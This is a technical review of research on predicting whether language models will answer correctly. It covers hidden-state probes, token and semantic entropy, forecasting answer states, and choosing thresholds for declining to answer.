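Answering a trivia question usually takes one fact, which the model has either retrieved or failed to retrieve by the end of the prompt. In a multi-step problem, the model does most of the work after that point. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves a five-step problem in 77% of attempts (0.95⁵) and a ten-step problem in 60%. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may reflect how long and difficult the solution will be, but it can't show which attempt will contain a mistake. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) points out that even the same partial solution can lead to different answers when a model continues it several times.

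*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a capability gap, the model could not reach the right answer even from the start. In a near miss, it could still have reached the right answer from every point the researchers checked. A forecast from the question alone can catch capability gaps, but near misses are harder to predict because they happen on problems the model is able to solve.

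### Trivia probes on school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their trivia-trained probes on GSM8K, the AUROC for the six models was between 0.499 and 0.601, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and training the probes on more trivia didn't help.

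One proposed explanation for the trivia-trained probes' failure on GSM8K is that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions in the hidden states. But the same probes reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the number of steps is more likely to be the obstacle than the presence of numbers. The choice of layer also explains part of the failure. At the best layer for GSM8K, the probes reached 0.55 to 0.68, though these figures are slightly optimistic.

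The prompt asked for a boxed integer and gave three example answers without any working, and the models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write up to 3,000 tokens, it solved 83.5% of GSM8K. The trivia probes were therefore mostly predicting whether a model could solve a word problem without writing out any working.

When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself, accuracy rose from 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.67. This is probably balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of right and wrong answers that a probe identifies, because always predicting failure would score at least 0.56 on ordinary accuracy. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, the new figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72. The hidden states therefore contained a signal that the direction learned from trivia mostly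 missed.

Anthropic's P(IK) experiments let the model write out its reasoning, with ten worked examples in the prompt. The head trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.624 on GSM8K. Adding arithmetic, Python functions and missing-word passages to the training data raised it to 0.752, although none of these tasks are word problems like those in GSM8K.

The Anthropic team also gave the model part of a problem's solution as a hint. P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer, more consistently for the head trained on all four tasks. Hints from other problems lowered P(IK). A correct hint completes some of the steps, so the model has fewer to get wrong. In the five-step example, supplying three steps would raise the success rate from 77% to 90%.

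### Probes trained on mathematics

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict whether a majority vote over five samples would be correct. The table gives the AUROC on each set, then the AUROC on GSM8K for the probe trained on MATH.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
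| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.739 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.710 |

For four of the five models, the probe trained on MATH does nearly as well on GSM8K as the probe trained on GSM8K. For the fifth, the DeepSeek model, it falls close to chance. Probes trained on GSM8K transfer less reliably to MATH. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, the GSM8K probe reached only 0.662 on MATH, compared with 0.845 for the probe trained on MATH.

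The wording of a problem explains much of the result on MATH. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, a predictor based on word counts reached 0.77 and 0.76, only 0.07 and 0.08 below the probe. On GSM8K, it was 0.14 and 0.22 below the probe. Vocabulary is probably more informative on MATH because its problems vary widely in topic and difficulty, while GSM8K problems resemble one another.

### Code and the length of the prompt

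Code is easy to grade because unit tests show whether a program works. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, of which Qwen3-4B solved 178 on its first attempt. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits. The reported margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation between splits. With so few tasks, a different selection of tasks could easily move the result by 0.03.

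Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might have been detecting long prompts. To test this, the study fits a straight line that predicts each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the prompt's length, then subtracts the prediction:

h′ₖ = hₖ − (aₖ + bₖn).

Here hₖ is the k-th number, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and aₖ and bₖ come from the training tasks. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the signal. A straight line can't remove a curved relationship with length, but more flexible models using length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.657.

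Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, and the study doesn't control for it. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. If a third of the tasks belonged to each level and the model solved 80% of the easy ones, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, the overall success rate would be about the same, and a predictor that used only the level would have an AUROC of 0.85. Computing the probe's AUROC within each level would show how much the probe adds to the difficulty label.

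Here too, a question's wording is a stronger baseline than its length. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, a predictor using counts of individual words scored up to 0.86, while length never exceeded 0.64. The linear probes ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 across models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Qwen3-4B result, because Lugoloobi and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed.

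Most of Qwen3-4B's failures look like capability gaps. The model had up to four more attempts at each failed task, with its earlier code and the error message in the prompt, but solved only 20 of the 266. Persistent failures like these should be easier to predict than occasional slips. However, each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may have occurred because the program was too long to finish.

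### Does longer reasoning weaken the signal?

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much effort it puts into this. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, even though the model solved more problems. The table separates the three test sets behind that average and adds AMC, the school-competition problems with student ratings. (The paper gives slightly different values for the same model in different places.)

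| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

Most of the fall comes from AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems. At high effort the model got just two wrong, so the 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

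The same two problems account for another of the paper's findings, that a small neural network recovers some of the lost signal. At high effort, the network averages 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. But the network does worse than the probe on both MATH and GSM8K, and its whole advantage comes from AIME.

The decline on AMC is better evidence, because that test has 2,975 problems. The word-count predictor declined there too, from 0.692 to 0.625, so the cause isn't only in the hidden states. With more effort, the model probably solves many of the problems that look hard, and the remaining failures depend less on how hard a problem looks.

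Training a model to reason may also make its wrong answers harder to predict. Among four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning was the hardest to predict, with AUROCs of 0.739 on MATH and 0.640 on GSM8K, compared with 0.838 and 0.777 for the ordinary chat version. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used probes to predict a problem's difficulty rating from the last prompt token, both in reasoning models and in similar models without this training. The probes were not clearly better on reasoning models, and on programming problems the difference was close to zero.

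### What the first few tokens of reasoning add

If the end of the prompt is too early to predict success, a predictor could use the start of the model's reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe on the first four reasoning tokens of Qwen3-8B and predicted success on MATH with an AUROC of 0.84.

Difficulty explains much of that score. The 1,500 problems were half easy and half hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor given only which half a problem came from would score 0.77. Within the two halves, the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, so it also detects something other than which half a problem came from.

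That something may be the length of the solution, because David limited each one to 512 tokens. About 620 solutions failed, and 566 used all 512 tokens, so most failures were probably unfinished solutions. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Qwen3-4B wrote about 6,900 tokens per MATH problem and got 97% right by majority vote.

When a reasoning model's answers are labelled under a short token limit, a probe trained to predict correctness can end up predicting answer length instead. Kirin also found this problem in an experiment on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the grading software could read were correct.

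Kirin's main experiment used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and this one runs 48 layers four times. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded responses in which a detector found an answer already stated.

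The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But DeBERTa, a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same text, reached 0.770, so most of the information may be available without the hidden states. This result depends on which answer is graded, because some responses contain more than one final answer. When Kirin graded the first instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe reached 0.777. Kirin also cites *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), in which a probe did better than a model that read only the text.

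A second set of 1,164 harder questions shows how much the early reasoning adds to the prompt:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and features of the question | 0.681 |
| The same, plus the hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.709 |
| The same, plus the hidden states over the first 48 tokens | 0.758 |

The last step added 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089). The hidden states over the first 48 tokens alone scored 0.683, no better than the simple features.

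Kirin compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which controls for difficulty, and the probe still ranked most pairs correctly. It may do this by detecting when the model reaches a conclusion too quickly. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong response stated its answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. On GSM8K it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

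The signal can become much stronger later in the reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on puzzles that combine six numbers to reach a target. One example solution for making 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 starts with 6 × 75 = 450, then switches to 10 × 50 − 75. Probes predicted the final outcome better than chance near the start and reached about 0.94 by the end, when most of the solution was already written.

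Detecting a likely failure doesn't make it easy to correct. Nwadike and colleagues shifted the model's hidden states along the directions they had found, but this did not consistently improve its answers. When Luo and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a question, the interruption was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to correct a wrong one.

### Which answer is coming, and whether it is right

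A model can settle on an answer well before writing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict on the last of five lines. At each token before the verdict, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would give each verdict if it had to continue with one immediately. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and never switched sides afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared.

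This preference predicts which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is correct. When asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model answered 84% of 64 questions correctly. Its preference just before the verdict always matched its answer, even when that answer was wrong. In eight of the ten errors, the model had met the standard for commitment, on average 19 tokens before giving its answer.

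A probe can appear to predict whether the model will be right when it only detects which answer the model will give. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 80% of the questions in a dataset, and the model says "yes" half the time regardless of the question. Then 80% of its "yes" answers and 20% of its "no" answers are right, and a probe that detects only which answer the model will give would have an AUROC of 0.80. Making each answer right equally often in the dataset, or computing the AUROC separately for each answer the model gives, removes this shortcut. Kirin dealt with a related problem by including the correct option among the question features, because the hidden states already contained information about it.

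### Frontier models

Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of most frontier models, so they usually have to ask the models to predict whether they will succeed. Barkan and colleagues did this for coding tasks and found that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success or at updating their estimates during multi-step tasks. However, overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models tested.

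Models that work as agents can greatly overestimate their chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Forecasts made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant.

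*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares how well three frontier models and six smaller ones predict their own behaviour, including their performance on a capability test. The frontier models were not detectably more accurate, and their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. These predictions seem to be based on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which is public information in Ashuach and colleagues' sense.

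## Comparison with scores computed after an answer exists

A score computed from the question alone can't reflect which answer the model gives. If a model has a 30% chance of naming the wrong country for Hungerford, the score is the same whether the model writes "Ireland", which is wrong, or "United Kingdom", which is right. A score computed afterwards can take the actual answer into account, although some popular ones don't. In experiments, scoring after the answer exists improves AUROC by anywhere from nothing to more than 0.1, and a few question-only probes even do better than the post-generation scores they are compared with.

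### The main post-generation scores

Answer probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Long answers have small products, so most studies adjust for length, often by taking the geometric mean. If the two tokens of "United Kingdom" had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.98, the product would be 0.69 and the geometric mean 0.83.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

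H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) interprets high entropy in the model's next-token probabilities as a sign that many continuations were plausible. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. Detectors usually average entropy over the whole answer, which can hide a high value at the important token. For example, if the token naming a country has an entropy of 0.80 and the other 15 tokens in the sentence have entropy near zero, the average is about 0.05.

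Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the calculation:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each follows from the other, so "United Kingdom" and "It's in the UK" form one group.
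3. Apply the entropy formula to the share of answers in each group.

If seven answers place Hungerford in the United Kingdom, two in Ireland and one in Australia, the semantic entropy is again 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

The fourth approach is to train a probe on the answer's hidden states. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input for such probes on seven datasets. When the test questions resembled the training questions, more elaborate inputs rarely beat a linear probe on plain hidden states or attention patterns. The linear probe's advantage shrank considerably on unfamiliar datasets.

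### Two answers to the same question

The table shows how these scores treat two possible answers about Hungerford. For simplicity, it assumes that each country is a single token.

| Score | Model writes "United Kingdom" | Model writes "Ireland" |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect question-only score (error risk) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Token entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answer probability | 0.70 | 0.20 |
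| Probe on the answer token | Can differ | Can differ |

Token entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens, not on which one the model picks, so a system could compute it for a one-token answer before answering. Semantic entropy requires answers, but it describes the question rather than any one answer. The ceiling on question-only scores therefore also applies to semantic entropy when a model samples its answers.

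Even scores that can differ between answers to the same question often carry more information about the question than about the answer. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of token-level certainty on five reasoning models, using contest mathematics and difficult science questions. They measured how well certainty ranked questions by the model's success rate, and how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question. On average over the datasets, every measure was better at ranking questions, for every model. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at ranking answers to the same question.

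The comparison somewhat favours ranking questions, because each question's score is an average over many responses, while each response has only its own score. But the timing also differs, since certainty near the beginning of a response already reflects the question's difficulty, while the weaker signal of whether that response is right is concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, this weaker signal was strongest in the tokens of the final answer.

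Kirin found a similar pattern in logic questions with the options true, false and unknown, using a probe trained to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's choice 17% of the time. When the model chose different options in two answers to the same question, the probe matched each answer's option 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. So before the model states its answer, its hidden states may reveal more about the correct answer than about the one it will give.

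### Matched results with a source text

Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained the same kinds of probe on the prompt's tokens and on the answer's tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the best prompt probe, then of the best answer probe. The best probe was attention-weighted in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, two simple baselines, the prompt's length (0.595) and the model's yes-or-no self-assessment (0.593), did slightly better than the best prompt probe.

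| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.692 → 0.801 | 0.663 → 0.680 | 0.625 → 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.802 → 0.834 | 0.712 → 0.744 | 0.588 → 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.857 → 0.875 | 0.815 → 0.773 | 0.748 → 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.770 → 0.821 | 0.741 → 0.750 | 0.655 → 0.728 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.780 → 0.798 | 0.716 → 0.725 | 0.633 → 0.693 |
| **Average** | 0.780 → 0.826 | 0.729 → 0.734 | 0.650 → 0.715 |

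Computing the score after the model answers raises AUROC by 4.6 points on SQuAD, 0.5 on Natural Questions and 6.5 on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report average deficits of 4.32% on SQuAD and 6.55% on HotpotQA for scores computed from the question alone, but these figures are in AUROC points, not percentages. Their SQuAD figure is slightly lower than 4.6 because it compares only probes trained on soft labels.

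These gaps may not apply to questions that a model answers from memory, because all the prompts, including those for SQuAD, contain a source text. The model mainly has to find the answer in that text, and a probe on the prompt has access to the same text.

The HotpotQA column is also less reliable than the others, and some of its entries may be copying errors. Scores computed after the answer are identical under greedy and soft labels for three of the five models, and differ by 0.01 points for a fourth. Before the answer, such suspicious matches affect two models.

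For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the probe scores 4.2 points higher before the model answers than after. With 1,500 test questions, this difference is probably more than noise, although it is the most extreme of 15 comparisons. The post-generation probe reads only the answer's tokens, which may carry less information about the passage than the prompt's tokens do. An ideal predictor that saw both the prompt and the answer would do at least as well as one that saw only the prompt, because it could ignore the answer.

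Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest that waiting helps more when answers are longer and need more reasoning. Their additional datasets support this only in part:

- On MMLU-Pro, where the answer is a single letter, waiting adds only about 1 point for both models tested.
- On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it adds about 1 point or less for three of four models, but 10.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.
- On RAGTruth, where the answers are long, waiting should help most. The best post-generation score leads by 6.4 and 1.5 points for two models, but the prompt probe leads by 6.6 for the third. The 6.4-point lead comes from an entropy score identical to the same model's score on BoolQ, which may be another copying error.

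How well a score predicts wrong answers depends more on how it uses the answer than on whether an answer exists. The soft-label probe on the prompt beats the average token entropy of the finished answer in 13 of the 15 main comparisons, with a mean AUROC of 0.720 against 0.609.

The graded answer seems to be the one each model gives at temperature 0. The prompt fully determines that answer, so the post-generation probe's advantage comes from easier access to information, not from extra information about which of several possible answers the model sampled. The gap could be larger with sampled answers.

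### Trivia answered from memory

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a clearer advantage for waiting until the model has begun to answer. They gave seven small models 500 TriviaQA questions without source texts and compared linear probes with answer confidence, which is the answer's probability adjusted for length. The table gives the AUROC of a probe before the answer, of a probe at the best of five positions (the end of the prompt and the first four answer tokens), and of answer confidence.

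| Model | Probe before the answer | Probe at the best position | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Answer confidence outperforms the best-position probe for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. It outperforms the probe that uses only the prompt for all seven models, by an average of 0.09.

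The paper's figures are partly inconsistent. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia 6.9B, but the main comparison gives 0.101. The abstract's figure is close to the gap of 0.158 for the probe before the answer, so it may come from that comparison. Roy and colleagues also report that three models' probes do best before the answer. If so, the first two columns should be equal for those models, but the second is 0.04 to 0.06 higher. The two sets of results may use different layers, in which case the first column could understate how well a probe can do before the answer.

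The probes were probably weak as well. Each was trained on only 400 questions, and the one for Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.630 before the model answered. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a difference-of-averages probe on tens of thousands of TriviaQA questions and reached 0.758 with the same model. That is about the same as the 0.752 that answer confidence reached here, though the prompts and grading differed.

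The probabilities of an answer's first token are available at the end of the prompt, so for short answers Roy and colleagues are only partly right that confidence scores can't exist before the model answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared how well a hidden-state probe and the entropy of that first token separate questions with at least one correct answer in six from those with none. The probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher for a Llama model and 0.11 higher for a Gemma model, but the two methods were nearly equal for a Qwen model, at 0.877 and 0.879.

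The probe's lead depended partly on questions that the models declined to answer. First-token entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The probe might therefore better suit a system whose main task is to detect whether a question is answerable.

A weak post-generation method can also make early prediction look better than it is. Guo and colleagues report that on TruthfulQA, their HalluTracer probe, which uses only the prompt, beats HalluGuard, which uses the finished answer, by 15 to 29 points. But HalluGuard's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61, close to guessing, so the result doesn't show that early prediction is better in general.

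### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Because semantic entropy describes the question, a probe could learn to predict it without generating ten answers each time. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to do this. They sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated the semantic entropy, and split the questions into high and low groups at the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between each value and its group's average. A logistic regression then predicts the group from a hidden state, either at the last prompt token or near the end of a single answer.

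This training needs no reference answers but, like EliCal's agreement labels, it treats a consistent mistake the same as a consistently right answer.

Probes that read the answer predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that read only the prompt were slightly worse. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, some scores were very high even in early layers, probably because the dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers and therefore low entropy, which a probe can predict just by recognizing the question format.

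When Kossen and colleagues used the probes to predict errors on familiar datasets, those trained on entropy did about as well as those trained on correctness. The correctness probes performed similarly whether they used the last prompt token or the answer. This suggests that waiting for the answer adds little when answers are short, although the paper shows these results only as curves, so small differences are hard to judge.

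On unfamiliar datasets, probes trained on entropy beat probes trained on correctness in all six settings tested, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is more internal to the model than correctness, which also depends on outside facts and imperfect graders. But the main comparison used probes that had read an answer, so the advantage may differ for probes that read only the prompt. The probes also performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten answers.

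Semantic entropy probes may be less useful for code. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applied them to programming tasks, both near the start of generation and after a complete program, and found that their scores correlated only weakly with correctness. Unlike most trivia answers, programs can be tested by running them, and the probes were not a good substitute for that.

### Forecasting the answer's hidden states

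*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, November 2026) gets an early score less directly. It trains a second network to forecast the hidden states that a model will have while it answers, then scores the forecast with a probe trained on real answers.

The target is the average hidden state over an answer's tokens, at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. He and Jiralerspong collected four sampled answers to each of 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They measured accuracy as the share of the variation between prompts that the forecast explains:

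R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖μ̂ᵢ − Āᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖Āᵢ − Ā‖².

Here μ̂ᵢ is the forecast for prompt i, Āᵢ is the actual average over its answers, and Ā is the average over all prompts. A linear forecast from the last prompt token reached 0.784. A neural network reached 0.842 using that token alone and 0.881 using every token in the prompt.

A forecast made from the prompt can't contain information that the prompt's hidden states lack. It can still help, because a network can learn to forecast from answers alone, without the labels needed to train a probe. In the behaviour tests, the direct probes had labels for 1,596 prompts, while the forecasting network had learned from half a million additional unlabelled prompts.

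The tests covered deception and unsafe advice about self-harm, among other behaviours. In all four groups of behaviours, applying an answer probe to the neural network's forecast gave higher average precision than probing the prompt directly, though some of the gains were small. At least one of the four forecasting methods also had a higher AUROC than the direct probe in every group, but the best method was different each time. Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes the approach look better than it would be in use.

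He and Jiralerspong did not test whether the forecasts predict factual errors, and a high R² doesn't guarantee that they do. Most of the variation between answers probably comes from topic, language and format. The difference between "United Kingdom" and "Ireland" could fall almost entirely within the 12% of variation that the best forecast doesn't explain.

The network can also forecast Qwen3.5's answers from the hidden states of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 when it uses Qwen3.5's own states and the same amount of training data. Its forecasts therefore rely mostly on information about the prompt that both models have. Knowing whether Qwen3.5 has learned a particular fact may depend on the information found only in its own states.

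Some versions also forecast how much a model's answers to a prompt will vary, which resembles predicting semantic entropy. For Qwen3.5, the best version's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the actual variation, but for Gemma 4 the same version's correlation was close to zero. Variation in hidden states also reflects length and style, so it isn't a direct measure of factual disagreement.

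### What waiting costs

Ji and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds for the probe to score a question and 3.37 seconds for the model to write an answer of up to 50 tokens. At those speeds, answering 1,000 questions takes 3,370 seconds, and scoring them all beforehand adds 50 seconds. If the system then declines to answer 20% of the questions, the total falls to 2,746 seconds. Scoring saves time overall if the system declines more than about 1.5% of the questions.

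Predicting errors from the question alone saves little computation if the system is going to answer every question anyway. Answer probability and token entropy use numbers that the model computes as it writes, and a linear probe on the answer takes about as much computation as one on the prompt. Waiting for the answer adds a lot of computation mainly when the system could have avoided generating it.

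Semantic entropy takes much more computation, which Kossen and colleagues put at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer. Generating ten answers of the kind Ji and colleagues timed would take 34 seconds in sequence, and another model would then have to compare their meanings. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but still uses far more computation.

An early score saves more time when the output is longer. At the speed Ji and colleagues measured, a reasoning model would take almost eight minutes to write a 6,900-token solution to a mathematics problem. Modern hardware is faster, but running a probe still takes a very small fraction of the time needed to write a long solution. However, whether a long solution is correct depends largely on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the early score is computed.

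### Combining early and late scores

Two scores help each other only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an early and a late score each have an AUROC of 0.75, with normally distributed values and a correlation of ρ among right answers and among wrong ones. The best combination then has an AUROC of

Φ(0.674 × √(2/(1 + ρ))).

This gives 0.83 if the scores are independent, 0.78 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.76 if it is 0.8.

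Roy and colleagues recommend combining probes with answer confidence but did not test this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* provides some evidence that it could work. For the Qwen model, where the hidden-state probe and first-token entropy performed about equally well, combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone (interval 0.06 to 0.08). Under the assumptions above, two scores with AUROCs of 0.88 would have to be almost uncorrelated to gain that much, so the probe and entropy must have captured quite different information.

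Srey and colleagues found that adding answer probability or entropy to hidden states reliably improved their probes, while adding hidden states from more layers did not always help. All their inputs came from the answering process, so this result supports mixing different kinds of signal but doesn't test combining early and late scores. Kirin came closer to testing that combination by adding the last prompt token's hidden state to token probabilities and question features, which helped a little.

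The gain from adding an early score probably depends on which late score it is combined with. Answer probability is a single number, so a probe on the prompt can add a lot of information that it lacks, such as the topic or how famous a name is. A good probe on the last answer token already has access to the prompt through the model's attention, so the early score has less to add. None of these studies tests an early score combined with such a probe on factual questions.

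A system can also use each signal for a different decision. Zhou and colleagues used certainty at the start of a response to decide how many responses to generate for a question, and certainty near the end to weight each response's vote. Their method averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens came from the early signal. Weighting the votes improved accuracy on average, but the benefit varied between models.

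## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

To act on a probe's score, a system needs a threshold. It answers the questions that score on one side of the threshold and handles the rest differently. The best threshold depends on how often the model is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### From a score to a threshold

The usual starting point is to calibrate the scores, so that they match observed error rates. Lugoloobi and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a curve to held-out questions:

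r̂ = σ(a·s + b),

where s is the raw score, r̂ is the estimated error risk, and a and b are the only two numbers to fit. If higher scores mean more risk, a is positive and the ranking of the questions stays the same.

The next step is to put a price on each mistake. Suppose a wrong answer costs W, and declining a question that the model would have answered correctly costs N. For a question with risk r, answering costs rW on average and declining costs (1 − r)N. Declining is therefore cheaper when

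r > N/(W + N).

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should decline whenever the risk exceeds 0.2. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

Another option is to skip calibration, try several thresholds on held-out questions and keep the one that works best. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) did this with the confidence that three commercial models stated along with a provisional answer. GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 0.85, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. The best threshold was 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the system accepted an answer from either of the latter two only if the model stated complete certainty. This method works with badly calibrated scores, but a change in costs requires a new search.

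### The same threshold with fewer errors

Suppose a model would answer 300 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and a threshold flags 60% of those questions and 20% of the ones it would answer correctly. If the scores are normally distributed, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78, similar to that of the better trivia probes. The table compares this model with an improved one that makes 50 errors, assuming the threshold still flags the same percentage of each group.

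| | 300 errors | 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Correct answers flagged | 140 | 190 |
| Total flagged | 320 | 220 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 56% | 14% |
| Error rate among the other questions | 18% | 2.6% |

The AUROC is the same for both models, but the threshold's effects differ. For the weaker model, it prevents 180 wrong answers and causes 140 needless refusals, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least 0.78 times as bad as a needless refusal. For the better model, it prevents 30 wrong answers and causes 190 needless refusals, so a wrong answer would have to be more than 6.3 times as bad.

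The old calibration also becomes wrong. The overall odds of an error fall from 300:700 to 50:950, a factor of about eight, and the odds for each question fall by the same factor. A question that the old curve puts at 50% risk now has an 11% risk. Refitting the curve corrects this, but the system then flags fewer questions and catches fewer of the errors. It can catch even fewer if the remaining errors are harder to predict, as they were when GPT-OSS-20B was run at higher reasoning effort on competition problems.

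Checking a threshold on new questions takes more labels as errors become rarer. In the second case, grading 100 flagged questions would estimate the 14% error rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Grading 100 unflagged questions would turn up only two or three errors, too few to show whether more errors are going unflagged than before.

### Declining to answer

The simplest response to a warning is to decline to answer, but this usually loses some correct answers. Mistral 7B, for example, lost some on PopQA after it learned to use an "I don't know" token. Roy and colleagues suggest early warnings for medical, legal and financial questions, where it may be better to block an answer than to withdraw it later.

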